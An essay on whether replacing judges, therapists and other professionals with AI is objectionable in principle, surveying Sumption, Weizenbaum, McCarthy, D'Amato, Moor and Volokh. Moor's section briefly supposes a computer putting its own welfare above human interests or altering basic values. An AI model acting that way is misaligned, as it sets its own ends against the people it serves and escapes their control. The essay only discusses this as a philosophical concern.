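# Is It Wrong in Principle to Replace Judges and Other Professionals with AI, and Does the Answer Depend on Machine Minds?

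## What the objection claims, and how to test what it rests on

The objection in principle to AI professionals is the view that a machine should not be a judge, juror, therapist or doctor, however well it does the work. Engineers could in time stop AI judges from making up precedents or treating one group of defendants more harshly than another, but someone who holds this objection would still oppose AI judges. Lawyers and philosophers have discussed the objection most fully in relation to courts, and they disagree about what supports it. Some say the machine's mind lacks something, such as feeling or comprehension. Others hold that only a fellow human being may exercise this kind of power, whatever goes on inside the machine. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, raises the possibility that little supports the objection, granting that being judged by a machine "doesn't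 feel right" but asking why this is not one more human bias that disregards the facts.

### AGI, the professions and the judge

The objection matters more as AI comes closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for systems that could replace human intelligence wherever an operation needs it. Later writers disagree about whom the machine has to match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. A Google DeepMind scheme, described in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, compares a system with people skilled at the task and grades it by whether it beats half of them, nine in ten, or all. The DeepMind scheme suits the professions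 better, because judges and other professionals need specialist skill as well as a good education. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here, but neither gave a definition or a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out.

All these definitions base AGI on what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues measure what it accomplishes and leave aside how, and the DeepMind scheme, according to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), requires neither consciousness nor sentience. Everyday usage is looser. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who observes that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or want to know whether the system has a soul or is conscious. Some researchers also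 hold a rival view, which *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls process-centric, that a system is genuinely intelligent only if it reproduces human-like processes, including consciousness and understanding. The capability definition is the useful one for the dispute over judges because it allows for an AI that does everything a judge does while nobody knows whether it experiences or understands anything.

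Professionals differ from most other workers in that they exercise discretion over other people's vital interests, and do so under a duty. A bus driver can kill people by driving badly, but has no discretion to decide what happens to someone's liberty, health or children. *Revisiting the concept of a profession* surveys definitions of a profession, and their most common theme is an ideal of service to the public good. Other themes include virtue and a special fiduciary obligation, roughly a duty to put the client's interests before one's own. According to *Profession and Professional Ethics*, clients need such protection because they lack the training to tell whether they need the expert's intervention or whether the expert is carrying it out well, and they cannot safely wait for the long-term results to find out.

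The judge is the standard example because this power is plainest in court. Legal judgement here means deciding what the law requires in a particular dispute or prosecution, with binding effect on someone. A patient may ask for a second opinion and a client may leave a therapist, but the losing party in court must obey, and the state will enforce the ruling. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *What a difference a year makes*, Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), gave this finality as one reason to hesitate over AI judges, since nobody can do much about a wrong decision after an appeal. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no judicial system in which AI replaces human judges, but the question is still a practical one. In a 2026 speech on the judiciary's website, Vos expects programs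 to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges do, and thinks economics will push courts towards them.

### Two tests

The first test is to imagine that the AI does the work perfectly. If the objection disappears, it was a performance objection, or technical barrier; if it remains, it is an objection of principle, or moral barrier. Doug Jones, an arbitrator and International Judge of the Singapore International Commercial Court, imagines a "perfect AI" in *Some Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to argue that even perfection should never lead us to supplant the human element in law. Simon Friis and James Riley used the same idea in a survey of 2,357 American adults, who rated occupations once with AI as it is and once with AI that outperforms people at lower cost, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. *Beyond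 Killer Robots* (2026) makes the same distinction for autonomous weapons, with questions meant to capture moral rejection of machines that decide over life and death, apart from any worry about civilian casualties or escalation.

Many objections that sound like matters of principle are about performance. Downes, for example, answers his own question by arguing that people sense countless variations in why others act as they do, even when they cannot name them, and that AIs are "still toys" beside a brain of 86 billion neurons. A better machine would overcome that objection. Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath also argue from technical and theoretical limits, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026). They look for the parts of a court's work that could admit high-performing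 models without offending due process. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives both kinds of reason for leaving judges their discretion. One is that relevant information, some of it moral, may never reach the data on which an algorithm trains. Another is that we may think human decisions morally superior or more legitimate, and only this reason would still apply if the machine were perfect.

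"Perfectly" here covers only what an observer could assess without knowing who or what had decided the case: the outcome, the reasons, the consistency from case to case, and the conduct of the hearing. If it also included being the right sort of judge, every objection would disappear by definition. Sorting an objection this way doesn't settle how strong it is. An objection of principle can be a bad argument, and a performance objection can be a conclusive reason against using a particular system this year.

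In the second test, the perfect AI also has a mind, meaning that it is conscious, understands what it is doing and can answer for it. Objections that no longer apply to this AI are mind-dependent, and the rest are mind-independent. The perfect-AI test has published precedents, but the second test was constructed for this report to compare the cases, and the people whose arguments it sorts did not put them in these terms. Using it requires no view on whether any AI is or could be conscious, which scientists dispute.

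"Mind" covers at least four capacities, and different objectors rely on different ones. Understanding is grasping what words and reasons mean, not just producing the right output. Dame Victoria Sharp appealed to it in a lecture she gave as president of the High Court's King's Bench Division. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* reports her saying that large language models do not reason as lawyers or judges do. Consciousness is having experiences. Neilson's *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (2026) reports that Peter Quinlan, Chief Justice of Western Australia, fears law could become "inhuman" without qualia, the raw feel of experience. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does. The fourth capacity is being able to suffer or undergo punishment, which gives a judge something to lose.

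These capacities don't always occur together. A dog has experiences and can suffer, but it can't understand a statute and isn't morally responsible for what it does. A company can pay a fine, and the law holds it responsible, though few people suppose that it feels anything. We can also imagine a being that understood every argument and acted on the best of them, yet never felt pain and had no reason to fear prison. So an objector who says that AI has no mind still has to say which capacity it lacks and why judging requires it. Lat reports in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, told an audience that AI cannot feel and cannot appreciate the gravity of sentencing. Appreciating gravity might mean knowing what ten years in prison do to a life, which is understanding, or being troubled by it, which requires consciousness.

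A fifth property, being a human member of the community whose law the judge applies, is not mental. An AI with all four capacities would still lack it. Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, came close to this idea at the same event when she said that AI "is of us, but not actually us". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also allows that there might be "representational or humanistic reasons" to preserve human judges once a model could decide the cases. Being human and being a member are separate requirements, and each needs its own defence. The court on which Jones sits has human judges from abroad who are not members of the community, and a legislature could one day make an AI a member by granting it citizenship.

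An objection can survive both tests without resting on this fifth property. Briggs, a serving Justice of the UK Supreme Court, complains in the lecture *AI and Civil Justice* (2026) that AI platforms belong to a few large, mainly American corporations that owe the UK no loyalty. This objection survives both tests because a perfect and conscious AI might have the same owners. But it depends on ownership, so it would not apply to a publicly owned AI, whether or not that AI had a mind.

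### Who is wronged, and whether anything outweighs it

An objection also has to say whom the AI judge would wrong, and the usual answer is the person judged. Vos, in an August 2026 speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), speaks of people's right to an independent and impartial decision by a human judge, and would resist autonomous machine decisions unless the parties give fully informed consent. But the fault may instead lie in the official's act of delegating. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) says that handing a morally weighty decision to a machine that lacks subjectivity "seems like cheating", because the people who run the system can avoid the guilt and regret that such decisions ordinarily bring. Or the wrong may be to the public. Briggs calls the replacement of judges a "democratic question", which the people, and taxpayers in particular, should settle rather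 than judges. The parties' consent can answer the first complaint but not necessarily the other two. If two companies agree to let an AI decide their contract dispute, neither can complain that it lost its human judge, but the official who set up the scheme may still have shirked a responsibility, and the public may still dislike having courts that work this way.

Some objections are absolute, meaning that no benefit would justify an AI judge. Jones's objection is absolute on its face. So is the Ljubljana Statement of May 2025, in which an association of European administrative judges says that AI "should never replace human judges" (quoted in *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence*). Other objections can be outweighed by a large enough benefit, and the public attitude that Briggs describes seems to be one of these. He expects AI to help people without lawyers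 bring a "tsunami" of small claims, more than the courts have the staff or money to hear. He guesses that the average taxpayer may let a robot settle a quarrel over a second-hand kettle, but would for now want a human where liberty, home or access to children is at stake. He thinks this threshold may well move.

A right that its holder can waive is different again. Lat would have accepted a ruling from a "judge-bot" on his own traffic ticket, but that doesn't give anyone permission to impose one on another driver, however much money the court would save.

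### Lord Sumption's case against AI judges

Real objectors seldom keep these things apart. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, is an example. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reported the view he set out in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. He accepts that AI can help with large amounts of material, for instance in complex fraud cases, but says that it should never replace the judge. He argues that AI lacks empathy, that people will not accept adverse decisions from a machine as readily as from a human being, and that the work of a judge "can never be impersonal". Not every English judge would go so far. In the same month Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI in deciding straightforward matters such as parking disputes, as Janes (2026) reported in *High Court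 Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*.

The claim about empathy can be read in two ways. Sumption wants a judge who can feel with people in "their failings and their follies", and he wants courts to check AI-generated material for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity". If empathy matters because judges who have it decide better, the objection is about performance, and a perfect AI would meet it by reaching those better decisions too. This version is also contestable, since feeling can lead a judge astray. Zoe McCallum, whose article Downes summarises, prefers the robot partly because things like the time of day do not affect its judgements. But one may think that a court owes the defendant empathy itself, and that a sentence which only reads as though somebody felt for the defendant is a pretence. Perfect performance would not meet that objection, but an AI that really felt for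 the defendant would, so this version is mind-dependent and rests on consciousness and understanding together. Someone might add that only a creature who has lived a human life can empathise with human folly, which would bring in the fifth property.

Sumption's second claim is a prediction about the public. It may fade as machines improve and people get used to them, in which case it was indirectly about performance all along. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos revised a similar claim, that people would never accept machines making emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives, because some might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a custody case. But if litigants went on resenting decisions they knew to be flawless, the objection would survive the first test, and probably the second as well, because acceptance depends much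 more on what people believe about the machine than on what is true of it. They might accept rulings from an AI that felt nothing and refuse them from one that felt a great deal. Sumption himself writes of decisions that "seem" to come from a machine. By that standard an AI that passed for human would do no harm, although he rules out the deception by insisting that courts be open about any use of AI. The remaining objection does not depend on whether machines have minds, but it is fragile. It concerns public confidence in the courts, which a large enough gain in speed or cost might outweigh, and evidence that litigants accept machine rulings calmly would refute it without affecting his other two arguments.

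The last claim is absolute in form. It easily passes the first test, since it is about what judging is, not how well anyone does it. The result of the second test depends on what "impersonal" means. On one reading, judging must be the act of a person in the philosopher's sense, a being that thinks, responds morally and answers for what it does. An AI with a full mind would then qualify. Sumption's remark that "moral and emotional response are important" favours this reading. On the other reading, judging must be the act of a human being, so no AI could qualify, whatever kind of mind it had. His phrase "an inherently human business" favours this one. The human-only reading rules out more but is harder to defend, because Sumption would have to say what a thinking, feeling, answerable judge lacks by not being human.

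Defenders of AI judges can answer both readings by arguing that the law values a different kind of impersonality. As Briggs recalls, judges swear to act "without fear or favour, affection or ill-will", and a machine, having no friends to favour, may do that more easily than a person. Sumption could answer that a judge can set favouritism aside and still respond to the accused as one person to another.

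## Weizenbaum and McCarthy in 1976: should a computer be a judge or a psychiatrist?

Half a century before Lord Sumption, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a very similar objection. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that we ought not to give computers the work of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if they could do it. John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, attacked the book in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". McCarthy saw no good objection to letting a machine treat patients if it could cure them.

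### ELIZA and the automated therapist

Weizenbaum came to the question through his program ELIZA, presented in 1966, which replied to people who typed to it in ordinary English. Its best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out largely by reflecting their own statements back to them. Psychiatry suited the program because a psychiatrist can ask about things everybody knows without seeming ignorant. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) reprints a conversation from 1965 in which a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, and the program repeated her statement with the pronouns changed. Much later she mentioned bullies, and it asked whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend's having made her come there. The program produced this apparent insight by following rules for playing back certain words and keeping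 certain themes going.

In a 1962 article, Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people. He proposed measuring success by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on, as Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation*. But people treated ELIZA as human even when they knew it was a program. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

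The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues wrote in 1966 that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. They did not expect it to replace human therapists, who would help design and run the system and would no longer have to see patients one at a time. The astronomer Carl Sagan looked forward to an attentive, non-directive computer therapist at a few dollars a session. According to D'Amato, Weizenbaum found such proposals nearly monstrous. He also had a personal reason to speak up. His family had fled Nazi Germany when he was 13, and Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him, and that he could not sit by while MIT behaved the same way.

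### The arguments the book runs together

Weizenbaum writes in the book's best-known passage that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He adds that the limits on their use can be stated only "in terms of oughts". This is in form an objection of principle, and it does not depend on any limit to what machines could do. Weizenbaum's *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) repeats a line from the book in which he sees no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But the best-known passage ends with a quite different reason, which makes the ban temporary. He says that since we do not "now" have any way of making computers wise, we ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

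If being wise means judging well, the perfect AI is wise, and the argument from wisdom is about performance. Weizenbaum might answer that wisdom also requires understanding, and that a machine could issue wise rulings without understanding them. In that case, a machine that did understand its rulings would count as wise, and the argument would depend on whether machines can have minds. Neither version of the argument rules out computers permanently.

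Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's intelligence is alien to human problems is harder to reject. As D'Amato summarises the point, a computer has no hand to hold and cannot know what two young people in love feel when they hold hands. It does not fear death, so it could not empathise with a defendant on trial for his life. In his answer to McCarthy, Weizenbaum argues that a computer must learn about the world differently from a child, so its intelligence must always be alien "with respect to a certain range of human affairs". Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford who had worked on AI programs for chemistry, dismissed much of the book as assertions of faith but found this point persuasive. In a review sent to *The New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) wrote that compassion and judgement need "the life-long experience of having been human".

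If a machine's lack of human experience might make its rulings worse, that is a performance objection. The machine might, for example, underrate how much it matters to a father to lose weekends with his child. If the objection stands even when the rulings are flawless, it is mind-dependent, but consciousness alone would not meet it, because a machine could have vivid experiences that were nothing like ours. The machine would need something close to a human life, with a body, a childhood and a death to fear. The objection also counts against some human judges, who may never have been poor, addicted or afraid of the police. Lederberg accepted that consequence, and wanted the people we trust for ethical leadership to justify that trust on the same grounds.

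Weizenbaum also held that some relations between people are valuable in themselves. Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford computer scientist, reports in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that Weizenbaum thought no benefit could justify tools that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He was worried partly by the pretence of sympathy, which a better imitation would not remove. His objection is one of principle, but it depends on whether the machine has a mind, as does the demand that a judge really feel for the defendant. Respect, understanding and love also require different capacities. Love requires feeling, and understanding requires comprehension, but respect might require only giving other people's interests their due for moral reasons.

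The argument suits psychiatrists better than judges. Therapy may consist partly in a relationship with another person. If so, a patient who never had that relationship missed part of the treatment. A litigant doesn't need the judge's love, and could fairly object if the judge loved the other side. But a court does owe litigants respect, and anyone who wants to exclude AI judges on this ground has to show that a court's respect depends on what goes on inside the judge.

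Weizenbaum also complained that nobody understands large programs, including the people who rely on them. According to Buchanan, he feared that managers and physicians would stop feeling responsible for what the computer decides. In a 1972 passage quoted by Berry, Weizenbaum wrote that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. Of all his arguments, this one fits courts best, since a losing party who cannot learn the grounds of a ruling has little to appeal against. But it is also the one most likely to stop applying as programs improve. Weizenbaum accepted that even a huge system can be comprehensible if it models a robust theory, and Buchanan pointed out that a program becomes less dangerous once it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

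So incomprehensibility is a performance objection. Giving the machine a mind wouldn't remove it, because a conscious judge could be just as hard to understand. The gap in responsibility is different, because if the AI were a moral agent, someone would be answerable for the ruling. Officials could still hide behind the AI, though, as people now hide behind a senior colleague.

Buchanan tried to assemble the book into one argument. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons." The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. Buchanan mainly doubted the first premise, noting that we sometimes want institutions to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote. Courts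 are a mixed case. A judge ought to disregard a litigant's wealth, charm and family name, which means treating the litigant as rather less than a whole person, but may need to hear about a defendant's whole life when passing sentence.

### Deciding and choosing

These arguments rest on a distinction between deciding and choosing. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, explains that deciding is a computational activity that people can eventually program, while choice comes from judgement and can include non-mathematical factors such as emotion. For Weizenbaum, the capacity to choose makes us human. Calculating the interest on an unpaid debt would be deciding, but settling which parent a child should live with would be choosing, because the judge has to determine what matters in this family, and how much, before there is anything to calculate.

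It is hard to say what makes a choice more than a complicated decision. If choosing means taking account of emotions, a program that takes account of them can choose, and people and computers differ only in performance. Weizenbaum seems to have meant something stronger. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he writes that "judgment" is the wrong word for a conclusion reached by logic alone, since such a process could have only one outcome. By that standard no computer could choose, whatever its results, because computers calculate. But human beings may not meet that standard either. The philosopher James Moor, whose reply to Weizenbaum comes below, observed that behaviour that looks lawless or capricious at one level may follow laws at another, and that our unconscious mental activity may itself be computable. Even if Moor is wrong, calling a judge's act a choice does not explain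 what a litigant loses when a calculation produces an equally good ruling. To explain that, Weizenbaum has to return to experience or respect.

### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's answer

According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum wrote in his book that even asking such a question, about a judge or a psychiatrist, was "a monstrous obscenity". This was a strange response, because he had an answer. He believed that some human knowledge cannot be put into words, so nobody could tell it to a computer. His outburst makes more sense if he thought the answer was irrelevant, and that a computer ought not to judge even if we could tell it everything. He needed to say which he meant. McCarthy's question also leaves out the judge's authority. If judges know nothing that we cannot tell a computer, then a computer could know all that a judge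 knows, but that would not entitle it to judge. A law professor may know as much as a judge and still has no authority to send anyone to prison.

In his review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy took one of its main points to be that computers should not be programmed to do certain tasks. He replied that a task which should not be done at all should not be done by computers either. This reply leaves little room for tasks that people may do but machines may not. Psychotherapy was the obvious test case, since both men thought that people should sometimes practise it. If a machine cured patients, McCarthy saw no objection except one from "new left" politics. He also found something menacing in Weizenbaum's remark that people who know who they are need not ask what they should do, and he thought that applying it to an actual case would take a priesthood.

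Weizenbaum replied bitterly in April 1976. He compared the talk of the "new left" to the older use of "commie", and said that McCarthy had misread the book. If the book had one main point, he said, it was that no single perspective, whether science, religion or the computer metaphor, is enough to understand the world. He denied having set limits on the computer's power to reason, but agreed that it was "genuinely a main point" that there are tasks computers should not do. He also gave a clearer reason for opposing machine therapy than any of those above.

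Weizenbaum wrote that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but he asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. After years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, he argued, many surgeons come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He accepted that a surgeon needs some distance while operating, but thought the surgeon should still remember that the patient is a whole person. He thought it even more important that nobody push patients into seeing themselves as mere objects. He feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image", and he could not see how a system that did so could cure anybody in a full sense of the word. He also thought the resulting picture of what it means to be human would do too much harm to human culture.

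The reply shows that McCarthy's test, whether patients get better, was too simple, since a patient may lose a symptom and be worse off. But the lobotomy comparison helps Weizenbaum less than he thought. Lobotomy is objectionable because it damages patients, so the comparison would not apply to a treatment that did no such damage. His objection depends on the word "necessarily", for which he gives no argument. One could ask people who confide in a program whether they have come to think of themselves as mechanisms. A conscious machine therapist might not remove the danger either, because a patient who learned that a machine could think and feel might conclude that people are machines. The objection is about what patients believe about themselves, and a machine's having a mind could either strengthen or weaken the belief that they are mechanisms. Human professionals can do the same harm, as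 Weizenbaum's own example of the surgeons shows.

Buchanan made a different objection, to Weizenbaum's reliance on conscience. Weizenbaum said that he was not asking others to adopt his criteria, only to have the courage to say no when an "inner voice" tells them that an act is wrong. He also asked why the duty to exempt life from being treated as an object should need explaining. Buchanan replied that if scientists give no reasons for halting research, the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions, and that knowing a stranger has consulted his conscience makes us no safer. McCarthy had a similar worry about priests, which baffled Weizenbaum, who said his point was that people need no experts to tell them what is right. But a rule that keeps computers out of consulting rooms also binds people who see nothing wrong with using them there, and those people are entitled to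 a reason.

### D'Amato's computer for procedural disputes

In 1977 Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, extended the argument from psychotherapy to judging. He thought Weizenbaum was insensitive to costs. Most people could not afford a psychotherapist, so their alternative to the computer was no therapy at all, and D'Amato found a touch of Marie Antoinette in the suggestion that they hold out for a human. He also cited studies in which therapists' patients improved no more than similar people who went without therapy. In his view, anyone who wanted to ban computer therapy, as some legislatures now do, would have to show considerable harm. He did not fully support it himself because such harm was possible. A program without the word "botulism" in its vocabulary might encourage a patient who thought he would feel better after putting the germs in a city's water.

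This is a good answer to the argument from respect and love, at least where no human therapist was available, because the machine then replaces no one. As D'Amato saw, it does not apply directly to courts. The parties don't pay the judge, and D'Amato knew of no part of the justice system where they could not afford one. (Lord Briggs's forecast of more small claims than the courts can hear suggests that this has changed.) D'Amato therefore looked for an area of law where litigation was expensive and it mattered little who decided. He chose preliminary questions, such as which court has jurisdiction and which state's law applies.

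His computer would use multiple regression, a statistical method for estimating how each of many factors affects a result. Researchers would code the relevant facts and the winner of every past case. A lawyer would type in the facts of a new dispute, and the machine would return a number, positive if the plaintiff should win and negative if the defendant should. A score near 1 would mean that the law was almost entirely on the plaintiff's side, and a score near zero would mean that the precedents were divided. A higher court could review every case scoring between −0.05 and 0.05, and its rulings would go back into the program. Juries would still find the facts. Where a state's public policy might override the usual result, the computer would suggest a second number and a judge would make the final decision.

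D'Amato asked what we would lose if judgements lost their "humanness", and whether "humanness" is a euphemism for bias. A judge may unconsciously favour deferential litigants, while a computer would do so only if somebody programmed it to. But he thought precedent would freeze, leaving reform to legislatures. If computers began to decide the merits of cases, people might feel dehumanised, and a machine without empathy might produce bizarre results, so he would keep a supreme court as a safeguard and go slowly. He thought criminal trials were the worst place to start, partly because an American jury can refuse to convict even when the law requires it, and a computer bound to follow the law could not.

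D'Amato treats all of these as drawbacks to weigh against the benefits, without showing that Weizenbaum was wrong to think some objections are of another kind. He does show that how strong the objection is depends on the question before the court. Hardly anyone, for example, would feel wronged because a machine had decided which of two states' laws governed a car accident.

### The one decision Moor kept for humans

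Moor (1979), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the more general reply in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* He started from the claim that how well a computer can decide is an empirical question. A record of success is enough where the standards are clear, as in picking winning horses, but where they are fuzzy, as in grading essays, we also need to examine the justifications for each decision. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections using more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In an early trial, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor put judging and psychiatry among the fuzzy cases, so by his standard the output of D'Amato's computer, which is only a number, would not have been enough to establish its competence.

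Moor used this to answer Weizenbaum's claim that computers decide on bases no human should accept. Weizenbaum had not made clear whether "bases" meant the machine's internal workings or the reasons it could offer, and he had not shown that either must be unacceptable. A computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice. Moor also argued that being an outsider does not make one incompetent. A foreign doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone in it, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never has one. Moor conceded that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders certain powers, but lack of competence need not be one of them. This concession matters for judges because a court has power over people as well as expertise.

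He then considered and rejected three general prohibitions. He opposed barring computers from every decision that humans want to make, because a better medical program could save many lives. He also opposed barring them from every decision that humans make better, because some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth a loss of quality. Finally, he denied that humans should always be able to override computers. If computers drove more safely than people and accidents soared whenever people took the wheel, he thought it would be better not to let people take over.

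Moor kept one prohibition, which was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or their order of priority. He reasoned that we judge every other decision by those values and have no further values by which to check a change in them. A computer might put its own welfare above ours, or come to treat inconsistency as good reasoning. He thought the prohibition would restrict computers very little, because people seldom revise their basic goals.

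Moor's reservation of value choices for humans may greatly restrict the use of computers as judges. Someone passing sentence has to weigh punishment, the chance of reform and public safety against one another, and legislatures rarely fix those priorities in full. The philosopher Deborah Johnson makes a related criticism in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025). She argues that humans cannot keep the choice of values entirely to themselves, because values are bound up with the way computers make decisions. If she is right, Moor must either let computers make some of the choices he reserved for humans or exclude them from much more than he intended, including a good deal of sentencing.

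Moor's exception also fits awkwardly with the perfect-AI test, because we can't say what choosing ultimate values perfectly would mean without using some values to judge the choice. He made the exception because we want computers to work for our ends, which is easiest to defend if computers have no ends that count. A conscious machine with interests of its own might fairly ask for a say. Moor set this problem aside by considering only computers that are not persons, partly to avoid questions of civil rights. He held that such computers cause their decisions but are not legally or morally responsible for them. The humans who delegate the decisions remain responsible, and they must keep asking how anyone has shown the computer to be competent and why using it serves our values better than using a person. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

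By the end of the 1970s the dispute had at least moved beyond what computers can do. Weizenbaum set no limit on their intelligence and Moor left the limit to evidence, but both thought a further question about values remained. They never agreed on what would answer it. Weizenbaum used "alien" both for a machine with no inner life and for one whose inner life was unlike ours, so readers cannot tell whether a machine with a mind would have met his objection. Lederberg came closest to raising that question. He thought it "unlikely and undesirable" that machines should ever be offered a share in human love, and in calling it undesirable he assumed that it might be done.

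## Volokh's proposal to accept an AI judge whose opinions persuade

Moor wanted evidence of competence before anyone trusted a computer with a decision. Forty years later, in *Chief Justice Robots*, UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposed a way to get that evidence for judges. He argues that if a program regularly writes more persuasive opinions than human judges, and we can protect it well enough against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge. He presents this as a thought experiment and allows that nobody may ever build such a program.

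### From interpreter to judge

Volokh begins with a program that passes the Turing test, meaning that people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. Developers might then teach it to converse like a lawyer and to write a full brief when asked why a client should win. He moves the program up through a series of jobs, starting with interpreting for witnesses who do not speak English, which few people would mind a machine doing.

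For each job, the program has to pass what Volokh calls the Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. In the test for writing briefs, ten lawyers write ten briefs each and the program writes briefs on the same issues. Ten retired judges, who don't know who wrote what, say which briefs persuade them most. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average lawyer. It doesn't have to match the best, because most clients could not have hired the best. He expects businesses tired of legal fees to pay to develop the software, which courts could then adapt cheaply.

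Next the program works as a staff attorney, drafting opinions for a judge. At first the judge tells it which side should win, but later it recommends a winner itself. For each possible result *r*, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*, and estimates how persuasive that opinion is, *P(M(r))*. It then recommends the result with the highest score. Comparing opinions is the only step that a brief-writing program doesn't already perform, so Volokh claims that an AI judge would be barely harder to build than an AI advocate.

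If judges almost never had to correct the program's drafts, and it also won an opinion-writing contest against human judges, Volokh would promote it to judge. Law firms do something similar when they make an associate a partner and stop checking every brief. He argues against keeping the program as a mere adviser because a human with the last word can bring back prejudices that the program avoided, such as favouring a friend's client or pleasing voters. Companies could try AI judges first in arbitration, where both sides consent. Fact-finding would need a different contest, scored on accuracy, in which human judges and the program assess recorded testimony where the organisers already know who is lying.

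### Why persuasion, and why only the output

Volokh scores opinions on persuasion because lawyers disagree about what is correct, fair or wise, and often think more than one answer is defensible. An evaluator can still say whether an opinion led them to agree with its result, and not just to admire the argument. Volokh thinks it makes no sense to call a judge bad at judging if its rulings keep convincing you.

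Volokh applies the same reasoning to how the machine reaches its rulings. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen had argued that an AI cannot really follow rules, because it has no commitment to them and has not lived the life that gives them meaning. Volokh replies by imagining two machines. Judge Hal applies legal rules written by its programmers, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If a panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. Robby's published reasons might not be what produced its ruling, but Volokh thinks human judges often cannot tell why they believed one witness over another either. Some philosophers hold that a right outcome must also come from the right reasons, whereas Volokh values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results.

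The proposal's weak point is that a good enough writer can make a poor case persuasive. Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. That experience helps against crude appeals to emotion, but may not against a program that writes better than any advocate they ever met. Such a program might persuade the panel that the landlord should win when it could have persuaded them just as well that the tenant should. The contest wouldn't reveal this, since the panel would read only the opinion for the side the program chose. The organisers could fix this by also showing the panel the program's best opinion for the other side. That would test the program's choice of winner, which matters more to the parties than how well it writes.

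Judges who develop the law often have to predict what a new rule will do. Volokh also concedes that a panel can only pick the prediction it finds most plausible, which may be wrong. He still thinks the contest is the best measure available, because people choosing human judges face the same difficulty.

### Compassion, legitimacy and hacking

Volokh replies to the worry that machines have no compassion by saying that we should want compassionate judgements, and that a judge that feels nothing can give them. The organisers could ask the panel which rulings are wisest and most compassionate, and the program might win. He compares it to a program that translates poetry, whose translations may move readers although the program feels nothing. This answers Lord Sumption if empathy matters because it improves decisions. It does not answer someone who believes the court owes the defendant real feeling,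 because Volokh says only that he does not see why a judge's feelings should matter if its opinions persuade us.

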